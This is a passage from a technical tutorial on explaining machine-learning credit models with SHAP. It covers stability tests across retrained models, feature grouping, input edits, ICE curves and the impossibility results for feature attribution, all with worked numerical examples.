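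The lender can avoid this mismatch by basing its decisions on the average output of all 25 models. By the linearity axiom, the average of the models' SHAP scores then equals the combined model's SHAP score, as long as all the models use the same background data and the scores are averaged with their signs. If the lender uses a single model instead, an averaged explanation describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and the reasons for a particular refusal have to come from the model used for that decision.

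### A stability test with 25 models

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether savings really matter more than employment history. The test takes four steps:

1. Retrain the model 25 times, varying whatever is random in its training, and check that the new models are about as accurate as the original.
2. Calculate the importance of both features in each model, using the same cases and the same background rows, with enough samples to keep estimation error small.
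3. Subtract one importance from the other within each model. Correlated features often gain at each other's expense, so comparing their separate averages and spreads would understate the variation.
4. Record the average difference, its standard deviation and the number of models in which the order is reversed.

Say savings come out ahead by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The usual test statistic divides the average difference by its standard error:

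$$Z = \frac{0.02}{0.08/\sqrt{25}} = \frac{0.02}{0.016} = 1.25.$$

This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.013 to 0.053. The 25 models are therefore not enough to tell which feature matters more on average.

With 100 models and the same average and standard deviation, the standard error would halve to 0.008 and $Z$ would be 2.5. The analyst could then say that savings matter more on average. But that says little about any one model. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the chance that a single model reverses the order is

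$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.08}\right) = \Phi(-0.25) \approx 0.40,$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Training more models measures this 40% more precisely but does not reduce it. Only an average over several models becomes more reliable:

| Models averaged | Chance of the reverse order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 44 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

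Caraker and colleagues confuse the two questions at one point. They state that the reversal rate is at most about 2.5% once $Z$ reaches 1.96, but their own formula, $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$ for $M$ models, gives about 35% at that $Z$ when $M$ is 25. For the single-model rate to fall to 2.5%, the average difference would have to be 1.96 standard deviations, which with 25 models means a $Z$ of 9.8. An analyst who explains one deployed model should therefore report the share of reversals along with $Z$.

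The threshold also gets less reliable as the number of comparisons grows. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and even if every pair were tied, about 22 would exceed a $Z$ of 1.96 by chance.

The same test works for Alice's own scores. The analyst should calculate them in each of the 25 models but set aside any model that approves her loan, since its scores explain a different decision. If many of the models approve her, that is also worth knowing.

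### An experiment by Bank of England staff

Besides retraining a model to see whether a ranking is stable, researchers can use simulated data to check whether it is right. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino describe an experiment that seems to show that correlation between features makes explanations unreliable. They simulated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

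They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They compared the top ten features with the true order and repeated everything 500 times. Rank agreement was close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement.

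Figures like these can look worse than they are, because a single misplaced feature can greatly lower the rank agreement over ten features. If the most important feature drops to tenth place and the other nine each move up by one, the agreement falls from 1 to 0.45. Misplacing the top feature is still a serious error for someone who wants to know the main reason.

The larger problem is that Cickovic and Serafino compare each explanation with the coefficients that generated the data, not with what the fitted model does. If a random forest relies on a correlated stand-in for the real cause, an explanation that shows this is faithful to the forest, but they count it as wrong. The same number therefore includes both the model's errors and the explanation's.

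Linear regression helps to separate them. Its marginal SHAP scores are $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ whatever the correlations are. The fitted coefficients should also be close to the true ones with this much data. Suppose the noise is as large as the typical spread of a feature, and the other features explain 90% of that feature's variance. The standard error of its coefficient is still only about 0.014. So if marginal SHAP ranks the features of the linear model badly, correlation has not distorted the explanation. There are other possible reasons:

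- Some coefficients may be so close together that even small errors in fitting them change their order.
- The features may have different spreads. A feature with a coefficient of 2 that typically lies 1 unit from its average gets an average absolute score of 2. One with a coefficient of 1 that typically lies 3 units away gets 3, so SHAP and the coefficients rank them in opposite orders.
- The software may have calculated a different kind of SHAP, such as the conditional version, which shares credit among correlated features.
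- The background sample may have been too small.

Cickovic and Serafino do not report enough detail to choose between these. Their experiment is good evidence against using one model's SHAP ranking to find out what drives an outcome, which Ragodos and colleagues also warned against. It is much weaker evidence that SHAP misrepresents what a model relies on.

### Grouping correlated features

Cickovic and Serafino recommend sorting features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one score per group. Caraker and colleagues give similar advice for features whose order is unstable. In their simulation with four groups of five features and a correlation of 0.9 within each group, features from the same group changed order in 48% of comparisons, compared with less than 2% for features from different groups.

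The simplest score for a group is the sum of its members' SHAP scores. The analyst should add the signed scores for each case before taking the absolute value. For the scores of 1.75 and −1.25 in the previous section, this gives 0.5, while adding the absolute values would give 3.

The other method treats the whole group as one player in the Shapley formula, so its members always switch from background values to the case's values together. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a model returns 1 if three yes-or-no features are all 1 and 0 otherwise, and the background is a single row of zeros. For a case with three ones, each feature gets 1/3, so any two of them add up to 2/3. If those two count as one player, they get 1/2 together and the remaining feature gets the other 1/2. Scoring the group as one player avoids hybrid rows that separate its members, but adding the members'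 separate scores is easier if you already have a chart.

The analyst also has to decide which features belong in each group. Caraker and colleagues group features whose correlation is above 0.5. But savings may have a correlation of 0.6 with both income and age, while income and age have a correlation of only 0.2. The analyst then has to judge whether all three belong together. A large group can also rank first simply because it has more members. It is best to choose the groups before looking at the scores.

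Grouping hides how much each feature in a group contributed. In the parcel example, adding +3 and −2 gives a group score of +1, which doesn't show that the model subtracts the packaging weight. If Alice's income is wrong in the lender's records, she can't tell from a score for "finances" how much that field mattered. This is most serious when a group mixes an ordinary feature with a stand-in for a protected one. A lender that puts postcode and income into one group called "economic circumstances" could hide that its model relies mainly on postcode.

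## Change the inputs by hand and compare the predictions

An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong about the model. A more direct check is to change an input, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. Cickovic and Serafino end their post by suggesting such "what if" changes as a way to move beyond attribution, but they leave the details for later.

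### Four edits to one credit application

Suppose a lender's model predicts default from an applicant's debt ratio (debt payments as a percentage of income) and number of late payments. It also receives the postcode but ignores it. The output is in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment:

$$f = -2 + 0.08\,(\text{debt ratio} - 30) + 0.5\,(\text{late payments}).$$

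An applicant has a debt ratio of 50 and two late payments. The log-odds are −2 + 1.6 + 1 = 0.6, which is a probability of 0.65. In the background data, the average debt ratio is 30 and the average number of late payments is 0.5. Marginal SHAP therefore gives the debt ratio 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, the late payments 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the postcode 0.

| Edit | Log-odds | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
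| none | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| debt ratio from 50 to 30 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| late payments from 2 to 0 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| both of these | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| any other postcode | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The edits agree with the SHAP scores. Both features raise the risk, and the debt ratio raises it more.

Now suppose the lender had sent a chart with a score of 0.4 for postcode. Conditional SHAP can produce such a score if people in some postcodes have more debt. If the chart presents postcode as something the model uses directly, the last row of the table shows that the chart is wrong. That row doesn't show that the lender treats all postcodes alike, because the debt ratio may still differ between them. Edits can only test fields that the model receives. Cickovic and Serafino recall the Apple Card case of 2019, in which women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. Editing gender could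 not test this because gender was not an input.

Removing the late payments lowered the log-odds by 1.0, although their SHAP score is 0.75. The two numbers differ because SHAP compares the applicant with the average of 0.5 late payments, not with zero. A fair test of a score's size has to use the same comparison as SHAP.

### The link between an edit and a SHAP score

The replacement effect makes that comparison. It is the average change in output when one feature is replaced by its background values and the rest stay fixed:

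$$R_i = f(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_{N\setminus\{i\}},\, z_i^{(k)}\bigr) = v_{\text{marg}}(N) - v_{\text{marg}}(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

The right-hand side is the marginal contribution in the Shapley formula when every other feature is already known. A feature comes last in $1/d$ of all orders, so this term has weight $1/d$. With ten features, the replacement effect gets a tenth of the weight in the SHAP average. The rest goes to terms computed from rows in which the method has also replaced at least one other feature.

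For some models, all these terms are equal. A model is additive if it is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature: $f(x) = c + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. Replacing $x_i$ with $z_i$ then changes the output by $g_i(x_i) - g_i(z_i)$, whatever the other features are. Every marginal contribution has the same value, so

$$\phi_i = R_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)].$$

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for marginal SHAP, and the formula holds even when the features are correlated. The credit model is additive, so its replacement effects are exactly 1.6 and 0.75.

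If the model is not additive, the difference between the two numbers comes from interactions, which are effects that depend on several features together. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work this out by splitting the output into pieces. The piece $m(T)$ is what the features in the set $T$ contribute jointly, beyond what any smaller set of them contributes. Then

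$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T).$$

SHAP divides each piece equally among the features involved, while the replacement effect, which Fumagalli and colleagues call the full effect, counts the whole piece for every one of them. In the first section's risk model, $f = 4a + 2b + 2ab$, the missed payment has a SHAP score of 2.75 and a replacement effect of 8 − 5 = 3. The two differ by 0.25 because the replacement effect includes all of the joint piece of 0.5, and SHAP gives the missed payment only half of it.

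The difference can be much larger. One model that Fumagalli and colleagues use is $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. If the features are independent and average 0, then in a case where all three equal 1, $x_1$ has a replacement effect of 4 but a SHAP score of 2 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 2.83. A match between the two numbers doesn't prove that there are no interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel.

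The comparison works only for marginal SHAP. When Fumagalli and colleagues raised the correlations to 0.9 and filled in missing features conditionally, the full effects became small, because the remaining features contained most of the missing feature's information.

Replacement effects also take little compute. For 20 features and 100 background rows, calculating them takes 2,001 runs of the model, compared with about 105 million for exact SHAP scores.

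### The procedure, step by step

1. Choose the cases. Some should be typical, some close to the line between approval and refusal, and some surprising, such as a refused applicant with a high income.
2. Write down what the explanation implies before running anything. For the applicant above, this could be "setting the debt ratio to 30 will lower the log-odds by about 1.6, and no other single edit will lower them as much". Without a written forecast, it is easy to interpret almost any result as support for the chart.
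3. Pick realistic replacement values. A good source is applicants who resemble this one in other respects. An unrealistic edit brings back the problem of hybrid rows.
4. Edit one feature at a time, then edit groups. If two fields always move together, such as the loan amount and the monthly repayment, change both.
5. Edit some features that the chart ranks as unimportant, using changes of similar size, such as one standard deviation. These are the controls. If they move the output as much as the top features do, the ranking is wrong or the chart is measuring something else.
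6. Run the model on the scale that SHAP used.
7. Record the direction of each change, its size, and whether the decision changed.
8. Repeat this on enough cases to report how often the forecasts were right.

The scale is easy to get wrong. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* explains that SHAP scores are on the scale of the model's output, which may be log-odds or probabilities. For an XGBoost classifier, `TreeExplainer` uses log-odds by default, while a lender's reports probably show probabilities.

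Changing the scale also changes the interactions. Suppose the background is a single applicant with a debt ratio of 30 and no late payments. In log-odds, the replacement effects are 1.6 and 1.0, and SHAP gives the same numbers. In probabilities, the edits lower the prediction by 0.38 and 0.24, but SHAP gives 0.33 and 0.20. The separate effects add up to 0.62, but making both edits together lowers the probability by only 0.53. An analyst who compared SHAP values in log-odds with changes in probability would find disagreements that don't reflect the quality of the explanation.

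### When the decision changes

A large change in the score may not change the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2020) shows that a feature with a large importance weight for the prediction may have no effect on the decision. It defines an explanation of a decision as a set of inputs for which changing all of them reverses the decision but changing only some does not. Which sets qualify depends on the lender's score cutoff. With the replacement values used above, the results for this applicant are as follows.

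| Lender refuses if the probability is above | Edits that reverse the refusal |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | the debt ratio alone, or the late payments alone |
| 0.30 | the debt ratio alone |
| 0.20 | only both together |

The SHAP scores are the same in all three rows. The late payments have a score of 0.75, but with a limit of 0.30, removing them would not get the applicant a loan.

Recording only decisions would also lose information. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* compares SHAP with edits on five datasets. The editing method multiplies one feature's whole column at a time by factors between 0 and 2 and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. The resulting importances had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.84 with those from SHAP, where 1 means identical proportions. When no number is negative, cosine similarity can be fairly high even if the two methods rank the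 features differently. For example, if four features have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the importance, reversing their order still gives a similarity of 0.67.

In one neural network that classified iris flowers, SHAP emphasised petal length, but editing the petal lengths had no effect on accuracy. This doesn't prove that SHAP was wrong, because accuracy changes only if the network assigns some flowers to a different class. Its probabilities could have shifted considerably without changing any of those assignments. Recording the probabilities before and after the edits would have shown whether they did.

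### How many cases to test

If the forecasts are right for 9 of 10 randomly chosen applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 60% to 98%. If they are right for 45 of 50, the interval narrows to about 79% to 96%. This calculation should exclude the borderline and surprising cases because the analyst picked them for being unusual, but they can still reveal faults that a small random sample would miss.

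Another way to summarise many cases is to count how often each feature has to change to switch the prediction. *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment* does this for the patients in its test set, using a search program to find altered inputs that switch each diagnosis. Many of the most frequently changed features had also ranked highly in the study's earlier analyses. Such counts depend partly on the search program. If it is designed to favour small changes, it will pick features for which a small change is enough.

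Editing inputs shows how the model behaves, not what causes the real outcome, no matter how many cases an analyst tests. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove that, under certain conditions, the average effect of an edit is nonzero only for direct causes of the real outcome. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, the dataset must include every relevant variable, no input may be a consequence of the outcome, and the data must meet a technical condition on how they reflect the causes. A lender can hardly meet these conditions, because illness, divorce and other events that affect repayment don't appear on the application form.

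### Sweeping a feature over its range

Changing an input once shows the model's output at only one new value. Suppose a model adds 1.6 to the log-odds whenever the debt ratio is above 45. Lowering the ratio from 50 to 46 leaves the log-odds unchanged, but lowering it to 44 reduces them by 1.6. An analyst who tried only 46 would conclude that the model doesn't use the debt ratio.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced a plot that avoids this problem. The plot, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature moves through all the values observed in the data and the other features stay fixed. The replacement effect is the prediction at the case's actual value minus the average height of the curve over the background values, so it can be calculated from the curve, which also shows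 where the output changes.

For the credit model, two applicants who differ only in their late payments have these curves:

| Debt ratio | Log-odds, two late payments | Log-odds, none | Probability, two late payments | Probability, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.8 | −2.8 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 30 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 40 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
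| 60 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In log-odds, the curves are always 1.0 apart. If the curves are parallel for every case, the feature doesn't interact with the others, so its SHAP score should equal its replacement effect. In probabilities, the gap grows from about 0.08 to 0.24 before it narrows again. The sweep also shows how far the applicant is from approval. With a limit of 0.30, the refusal turns into an approval at a debt ratio of just under 32.

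Averaging ICE curves over all cases gives a partial dependence plot, which can hide the effect entirely. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows from the rule

$$y = 0.2x_1 - 5x_2 + 10x_2\,[x_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The outcome rises by 5 per unit of $x_2$ in about half of the rows and falls by 5 in the rest. They fitted a gradient boosting model, and its average curve for $x_2$ was nearly flat. The individual curves formed two clear groups, one rising and one falling.

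They found a milder case in the Boston Housing data. On average, a random forest's predicted house value hardly changed with the age of the homes. To compare the shapes of the curves, they shifted each area's curve to start from zero at the lowest age. The shifted curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of house values. The prediction tended to rise with age in areas where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others.

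*VINE (2019)* points out that an ICE plot with one curve for every case soon becomes too crowded to read, so it is better to draw the case in question and a few dozen others. The ends of a curve may also represent people who don't exist. Goldstein and colleagues mark each case's actual value with a dot so readers can see how far the curve extends from it.

For tree models, the sweep can be exact. The output changes only where some tree splits on the feature, so one run between each pair of neighbouring split points, plus one beyond each end, gives the complete curve. If the trees split on the debt ratio at 200 different values, 201 runs are enough.

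### Replacing words and objects

Most text has no numerical range to sweep, and deleting words often leaves a sentence nobody would write. A minimal pair, which is two natural texts that differ in one word or phrase, avoids both problems.

For example, a bank's classifier flags the email "My card was stolen in Lisbon yesterday" as urgent, and the chart gives "stolen" a high score and "Lisbon" a score near zero. The analyst can replace "stolen" with "delivered", which should sharply lower the predicted urgency, and replace "Lisbon" with "Madrid" as a control. Several replacements are better than one because each new word brings its own meaning. If ten other cities leave the output unchanged, the model probably doesn't rely on the city's name in this email. The drop after the first replacement reflects both removing "stolen" and adding "delivered", so it can confirm the direction of a SHAP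 score based on placeholders but not its size.

Some words have to be changed together. Fumagalli and colleagues explain a sentiment model's score for "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", which is 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, against a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" lowers the score by itself and raises it when the rest of the sentence is present, because it signals that the criticism of the acting is not the reviewer's overall opinion. If an analyst changed "bad" to "good", the "but" would no longer make sense, so the analyst would also have to change it to "and" and treat the two changes as one group edit.

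For images, replacing an object with another plausible object is safer than blanking it out. If a chart suggests that a classifier diagnoses disease from a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, the analyst can paste in another hospital's watermark of the same size. As a control, the analyst can also cut out the original watermark and paste it back with the same software. If that alone changes the diagnosis, the model is reacting to traces of the editing.

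Earlier researchers have automated parts of this. Cheng and colleagues describe Causal Concept Effect (CaCE), which compares an image classifier's predictions with and without a visual concept. They also describe a later version for text.

### What a SHAP score cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a SHAP score can't always be used to answer even simple questions about small changes to an input. For example, the score for the debt ratio may not show whether a slightly higher ratio would raise or lower the predicted risk.

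Suppose three models use only the debt ratio, and the background data contains five people with ratios of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The applicant's ratio is 50. All three models return 0 at 50 and −2.5 at the other four ratios, so each model's average output is −2 and the applicant's SHAP score is 0 − (−2) = 2. The models' outputs differ at ratios close to 50.

| Model | Output at 45 | Output at 50 | Output at 55 | SHAP score |
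|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising near 50 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| falling near 50 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 2 |
| flat near 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both models have a SHAP score of 2, so the score can't distinguish them, but running them at 45 and 55 can. Scores can also differ when predictions near the applicant are the same. If the rising model returned 2.5 instead of −2.5 at the four distant values, its score would drop from 2 to −2, although its predictions near the applicant would not change. The replacement effect has the same problems because it equals the SHAP score in additive models. Only changing the input to specific values near 50 shows how the models differ there.

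The theorem needs three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linear means that in an additive model, each feature gets the score that its own function would get by itself. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. The proof doesn't cover conditional SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result.
- The feature can vary continuously near the case, or at least take many values, and some background data lie outside the small range in question.
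- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the case and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues consider every possible rule for guessing the model's behaviour from its scores. They measure a rule by its sensitivity and specificity, which here are its lowest chances of being right over all models with one behaviour and over all models with the other. For any rule,

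$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss reaches 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" reaches 1 + 0. Both total 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" means here. This result describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP misleads users about half of all real models. A user who knows that the model is linear can work out the exact slope from the SHAP score.

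The theorem covers recourse, which here means finding out whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. It also covers detecting spurious features, or checking whether the model reacts to something it should ignore, such as a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The scores alone don't justify that conclusion, according to the theorem.

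Errors can occur with simple models too. Bilodeau and colleagues consider $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the background data average 0 and $x^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1, the SHAP score and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models. Their proof assumes the average of 0, but their stated result omits it. For example, with $n = 2$, $a = 1$ and an average of 0.6 for $x^2$, the slope is +1 but the score is −0.6.

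They also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test cases. To measure each feature's actual effect, they changed one feature at a time to 20 evenly spaced values, within a tenth of its range on either side of its original value, and ran the network on each. In almost every test, SHAP was close to random guessing, both for the direction in which the prediction changed and for whether the feature had an unusually large effect.

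The poor result for direction is partly because they took a higher score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. But as the income example in the second section showed, the sign of a score also depends on whether the feature's value is above or below average, so even perfect scores for a linear model would do badly on this test. Two other results fit this explanation. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference value, so that no case fell below the reference. Gradients and LIME, which estimate slopes, sometimes did much better than SHAP on the tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

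Günther and colleagues ask whether a SHAP explanation reveals anything about predictions for other cases. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data that the known prediction alone would allow. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP rules out nothing, because such a tree can produce any predictions on a finite set of other cases and still have the same SHAP scores for the explained case. This remains true with any finite number of explanations. If the depth has a known limit, SHAP becomes informative, since a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs.

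The result of an edit may also hold only at the exact point tested. Günther and colleagues show a random forest whose decision changes back as soon as the input moves slightly away from the edited point. Approval at a debt ratio of 30 therefore doesn't guarantee approval at 31, unless there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In the credit model, the log-odds change by at most 0.08 per point, so at 31 they are at most −0.92. This corresponds to a probability of at most 0.28, still under a cutoff of 0.30. Without such a limit on the rate of change, the analyst has to run the model at 31 too.

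These results concern certainty, and practical tests can be more encouraging. *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), from the US non-profit research centre FinRegLab, summarises a study of lending models in which some explanation tools reliably identified important features, even for complex models. FinRegLab also reports that lenders can assess these tools without knowing the true explanation, for instance by comparing their outputs with each other and with objective benchmarks.

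### How many runs are enough

Once the question is specific, running the model repeatedly can answer it. Suppose the question is whether changes of up to $\delta$ in each of $p$ features can raise the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues try $n$ random edits within that range and answer yes if any of them raises the output. If no edit in the range can raise the output, this test never gives a false alarm. They state its chance of detecting a real effect as

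$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n},$$

where $L$ is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the inputs.

Their example is a watermark of ten pixels. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they say a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The formula underestimates the number of runs needed if the output rises only near the edge of the range, because part of the region that a random edit has to hit then lies outside the range. In the worst case, where the output rises only near a corner, the $2\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon$. Evenly spaced edits are more dependable. With these numbers, testing all combinations of three values per feature is certain to detect the effect, because every point in the range is close enough to one of the combinations.

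| Features edited together | Random edits, by the formula | Random edits, effect in a corner | Evenly spaced edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 9 |
| 5 | 224 | about 7,200 | 243 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22 million | 59,049 |
| 20 | about 209 million | about 220 trillion | about 3.5 billion |

At 1,000 runs per second, the evenly spaced test takes about a minute for ten features and 40 days for twenty. An exhaustive test stops being practical somewhere between ten and twenty features, or at far fewer if each run is slow or the output can change faster as the inputs change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features for any method that treats the model as a black box.

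A typical credit model has more than ten features, but an analyst rarely needs to vary them all at once. With three values per feature, testing twenty features one at a time takes 60 runs, testing all 190 pairs takes 1,710, and testing all 1,140 groups of three takes 30,780. Even the tests of three would miss an effect that appears only when four or more features change together. The calculation also requires a value for $L$, which is seldom known for a neural network and doesn't exist for tree models, whose outputs jump at each split. For trees, the analyst can choose the test values from the split points instead.

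## Interpret disagreements between SHAP and the edits

When an edit does not change the output in the way a SHAP chart implied, the chart may be wrong. But the edit may also have changed too few fields at once, not moved a value past a cut-off, or used a different comparison from SHAP. An analyst should rule these out before rejecting the explanation.

### Features that can replace each other

Suppose a model approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has a guarantor ($a = 1$) or owns a home ($b = 1$), and refuses it (output 0) otherwise. The applicant has both. In the background data, $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is 1 half the time.

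With nothing known, three of the four combinations lead to approval, so $v$ is 0.75. Once either feature is known to be 1, approval is certain and $v$ is 1. Whichever feature becomes known first therefore adds 0.25, and the other adds nothing:

$$\phi_a = \phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.125.$$

Removing only the guarantor or only the home leaves the output at 1, because either one is enough. Removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. An analyst who tried only the single edits would wrongly conclude that SHAP had credited two features the model doesn't use.

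A model that requires both a guarantor and a home gives the opposite pattern:

| | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP score of each feature | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Fall in output after changing one feature | 0 | 1 |
| Replacement effect of each feature | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output after changing both | 1 | 1 |

In the second model, changing either feature alone lowers the output by 1, and changing both also lowers it by 1. So single edits understate the role of features that can replace each other, and adding up the edits' effects counts the same drop twice when the model needs both features.

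Redundancy can also hide features from SHAP. If any one of three features is enough for approval, each gets a score of 0.042. With ten, each gets 0.0001, because nearly everyone in the background data is approved, which leaves little difference between the prediction and the background average to divide among the features. Editing pairs of features doesn't reveal their effect either, since the remaining ones still secure the approval.

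Working backwards is easier. The analyst sets all the suspected fields to their replacement values, checks that the output changes, and then restores the fields one at a time. If restoring a field brings back the original output, the analyst puts the replacement value back in. The fields still changed at the end are normally a group in which every edit is needed to change the output. For 20 fields, this takes 21 runs of the model, while testing every possible group would take more than a million. Restoring the fields in a different order may produce a different group.

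### Cut-offs and comparison points

An edit can also fail to cross a cut-off. In the previous section's example, the model adds 1.6 to the log-odds when the debt ratio is above 45. If a quarter of the background rows are above 45, an applicant with a ratio of 50 gets a SHAP score of 0.75 × 1.6, or 1.2. A single edit to the ratio can't match that score, because it lowers the log-odds by either 0 or 1.6. Replacing the ratio with each value from the background data lowers the log-odds by 1.2 on average, which matches the SHAP score.

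SHAP and an edit can even disagree about a feature's sign when both are correct. In the linear credit model (0.08 log-odds per point of debt ratio, with an average ratio of 30), an applicant with a ratio of 25 gets a SHAP score of −0.4, so the chart shows the debt ratio as lowering the risk. Editing the ratio to 20 lowers the log-odds by another 0.4, which makes the original value appear to raise the risk. The signs differ because SHAP compares 25 with the average of 30, while the edit compares it with 20.

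This may explain part of the mismatch in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which compares SHAP scores with the effects of changing 116 internal features of a language model. The scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, and no significant correlation with their direction. In the tests with a linear probe (a linear model that reads the internal features), the probe's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. A weight is a slope, so its sign is the same for every case, while a SHAP score's sign can vary.

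### Edits that break a link between fields

An edit can create an input as unrealistic as the hybrid rows behind marginal SHAP. Suppose a lender offers only 24-month loans and, ignoring interest, an applicant wants €12,000, which means repaying €500 a month. Let $L$ be the loan in thousands of euros and $M$ the monthly repayment in hundreds. The model's log-odds of default are

$$f = -3 + 0.6L - 0.8M.$$

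Opposite weights like these can easily arise when two inputs always move together, because the training data only constrain their combined effect.

| Edit | Loan the row describes | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | €12,000 over 24 months | 0.2 | |
| halve the loan | €6,000 over 12 months | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| halve the repayment | €12,000 over 48 months | 2.2 | +2.0 |
| halve both | €6,000 over 24 months | −1.4 | −1.6 |

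The single edits show that the model relies on both fields and which way each one moves the prediction. But the edited inputs describe loans this lender has never made. Someone who took the third row as a fact about borrowers would wrongly conclude that smaller repayments make default more likely.

The last row is a coupled edit, which changes linked fields together so that the link still holds. It shows how the model would treat a smaller loan of the kind the lender offers, but not how much each field contributes. The analyst also has to decide which fields should change with the edited one. If the lender offered 12-month loans too, the applicant could halve the loan and keep paying €500 a month, and the second row would be realistic. For looser links, such as between income and savings, the analyst can take both values from a real applicant who is otherwise similar.

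Agreement between SHAP and single edits is not reassuring here. If the average loan is €6,000, marginal SHAP gives the loan +3.6 and the repayment −2.0. These scores exactly match the single edits because both methods vary the two fields separately, though in practice they always change together. The two scores add up to 1.6, which matches the coupled edit.

The analyst can avoid artificial inputs by looking for real applicants who borrowed about €6,000 and otherwise resemble this one. Suppose the model gives these matched applicants average log-odds of −1.1, which is 1.3 lower than for the original applicant. The coupled edit lowered the log-odds by 1.6, so the gap must come from the remaining differences between the matched applicants and the edited one. Matched cases show how predictions vary among real people, but they cannot isolate one field or distinguish two models that agree on all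 real data. Good matches also become rare as the number of features grows. If a dataset has 10,000 rows and ten independent yes-or-no features, about ten rows will differ from the applicant in one chosen feature and match on the other nine. With twenty features, there will usually be none.

Predictions can vary with a field that the model ignores if the model uses a proxy, which is another field that carries similar information. In the credit model that ignores postcode, changing the postcode alone has no effect. Suppose the average debt ratio is 40 in the applicant's postcode and 30 in another. A coupled edit that changes the postcode and lowers the debt ratio by 10 points reduces the log-odds by 0.8. Lowering the debt ratio alone gives the same reduction, which confirms that the effect comes from the debt ratio. The coupled edit does not imply that moving would reduce the applicant's debts.

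### The logic-based criticism

Some critics argue that SHAP can be wrong even without these problems. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) contrasts SHAP, which averages the model's output, with explanations based on whether the prediction can change at all.

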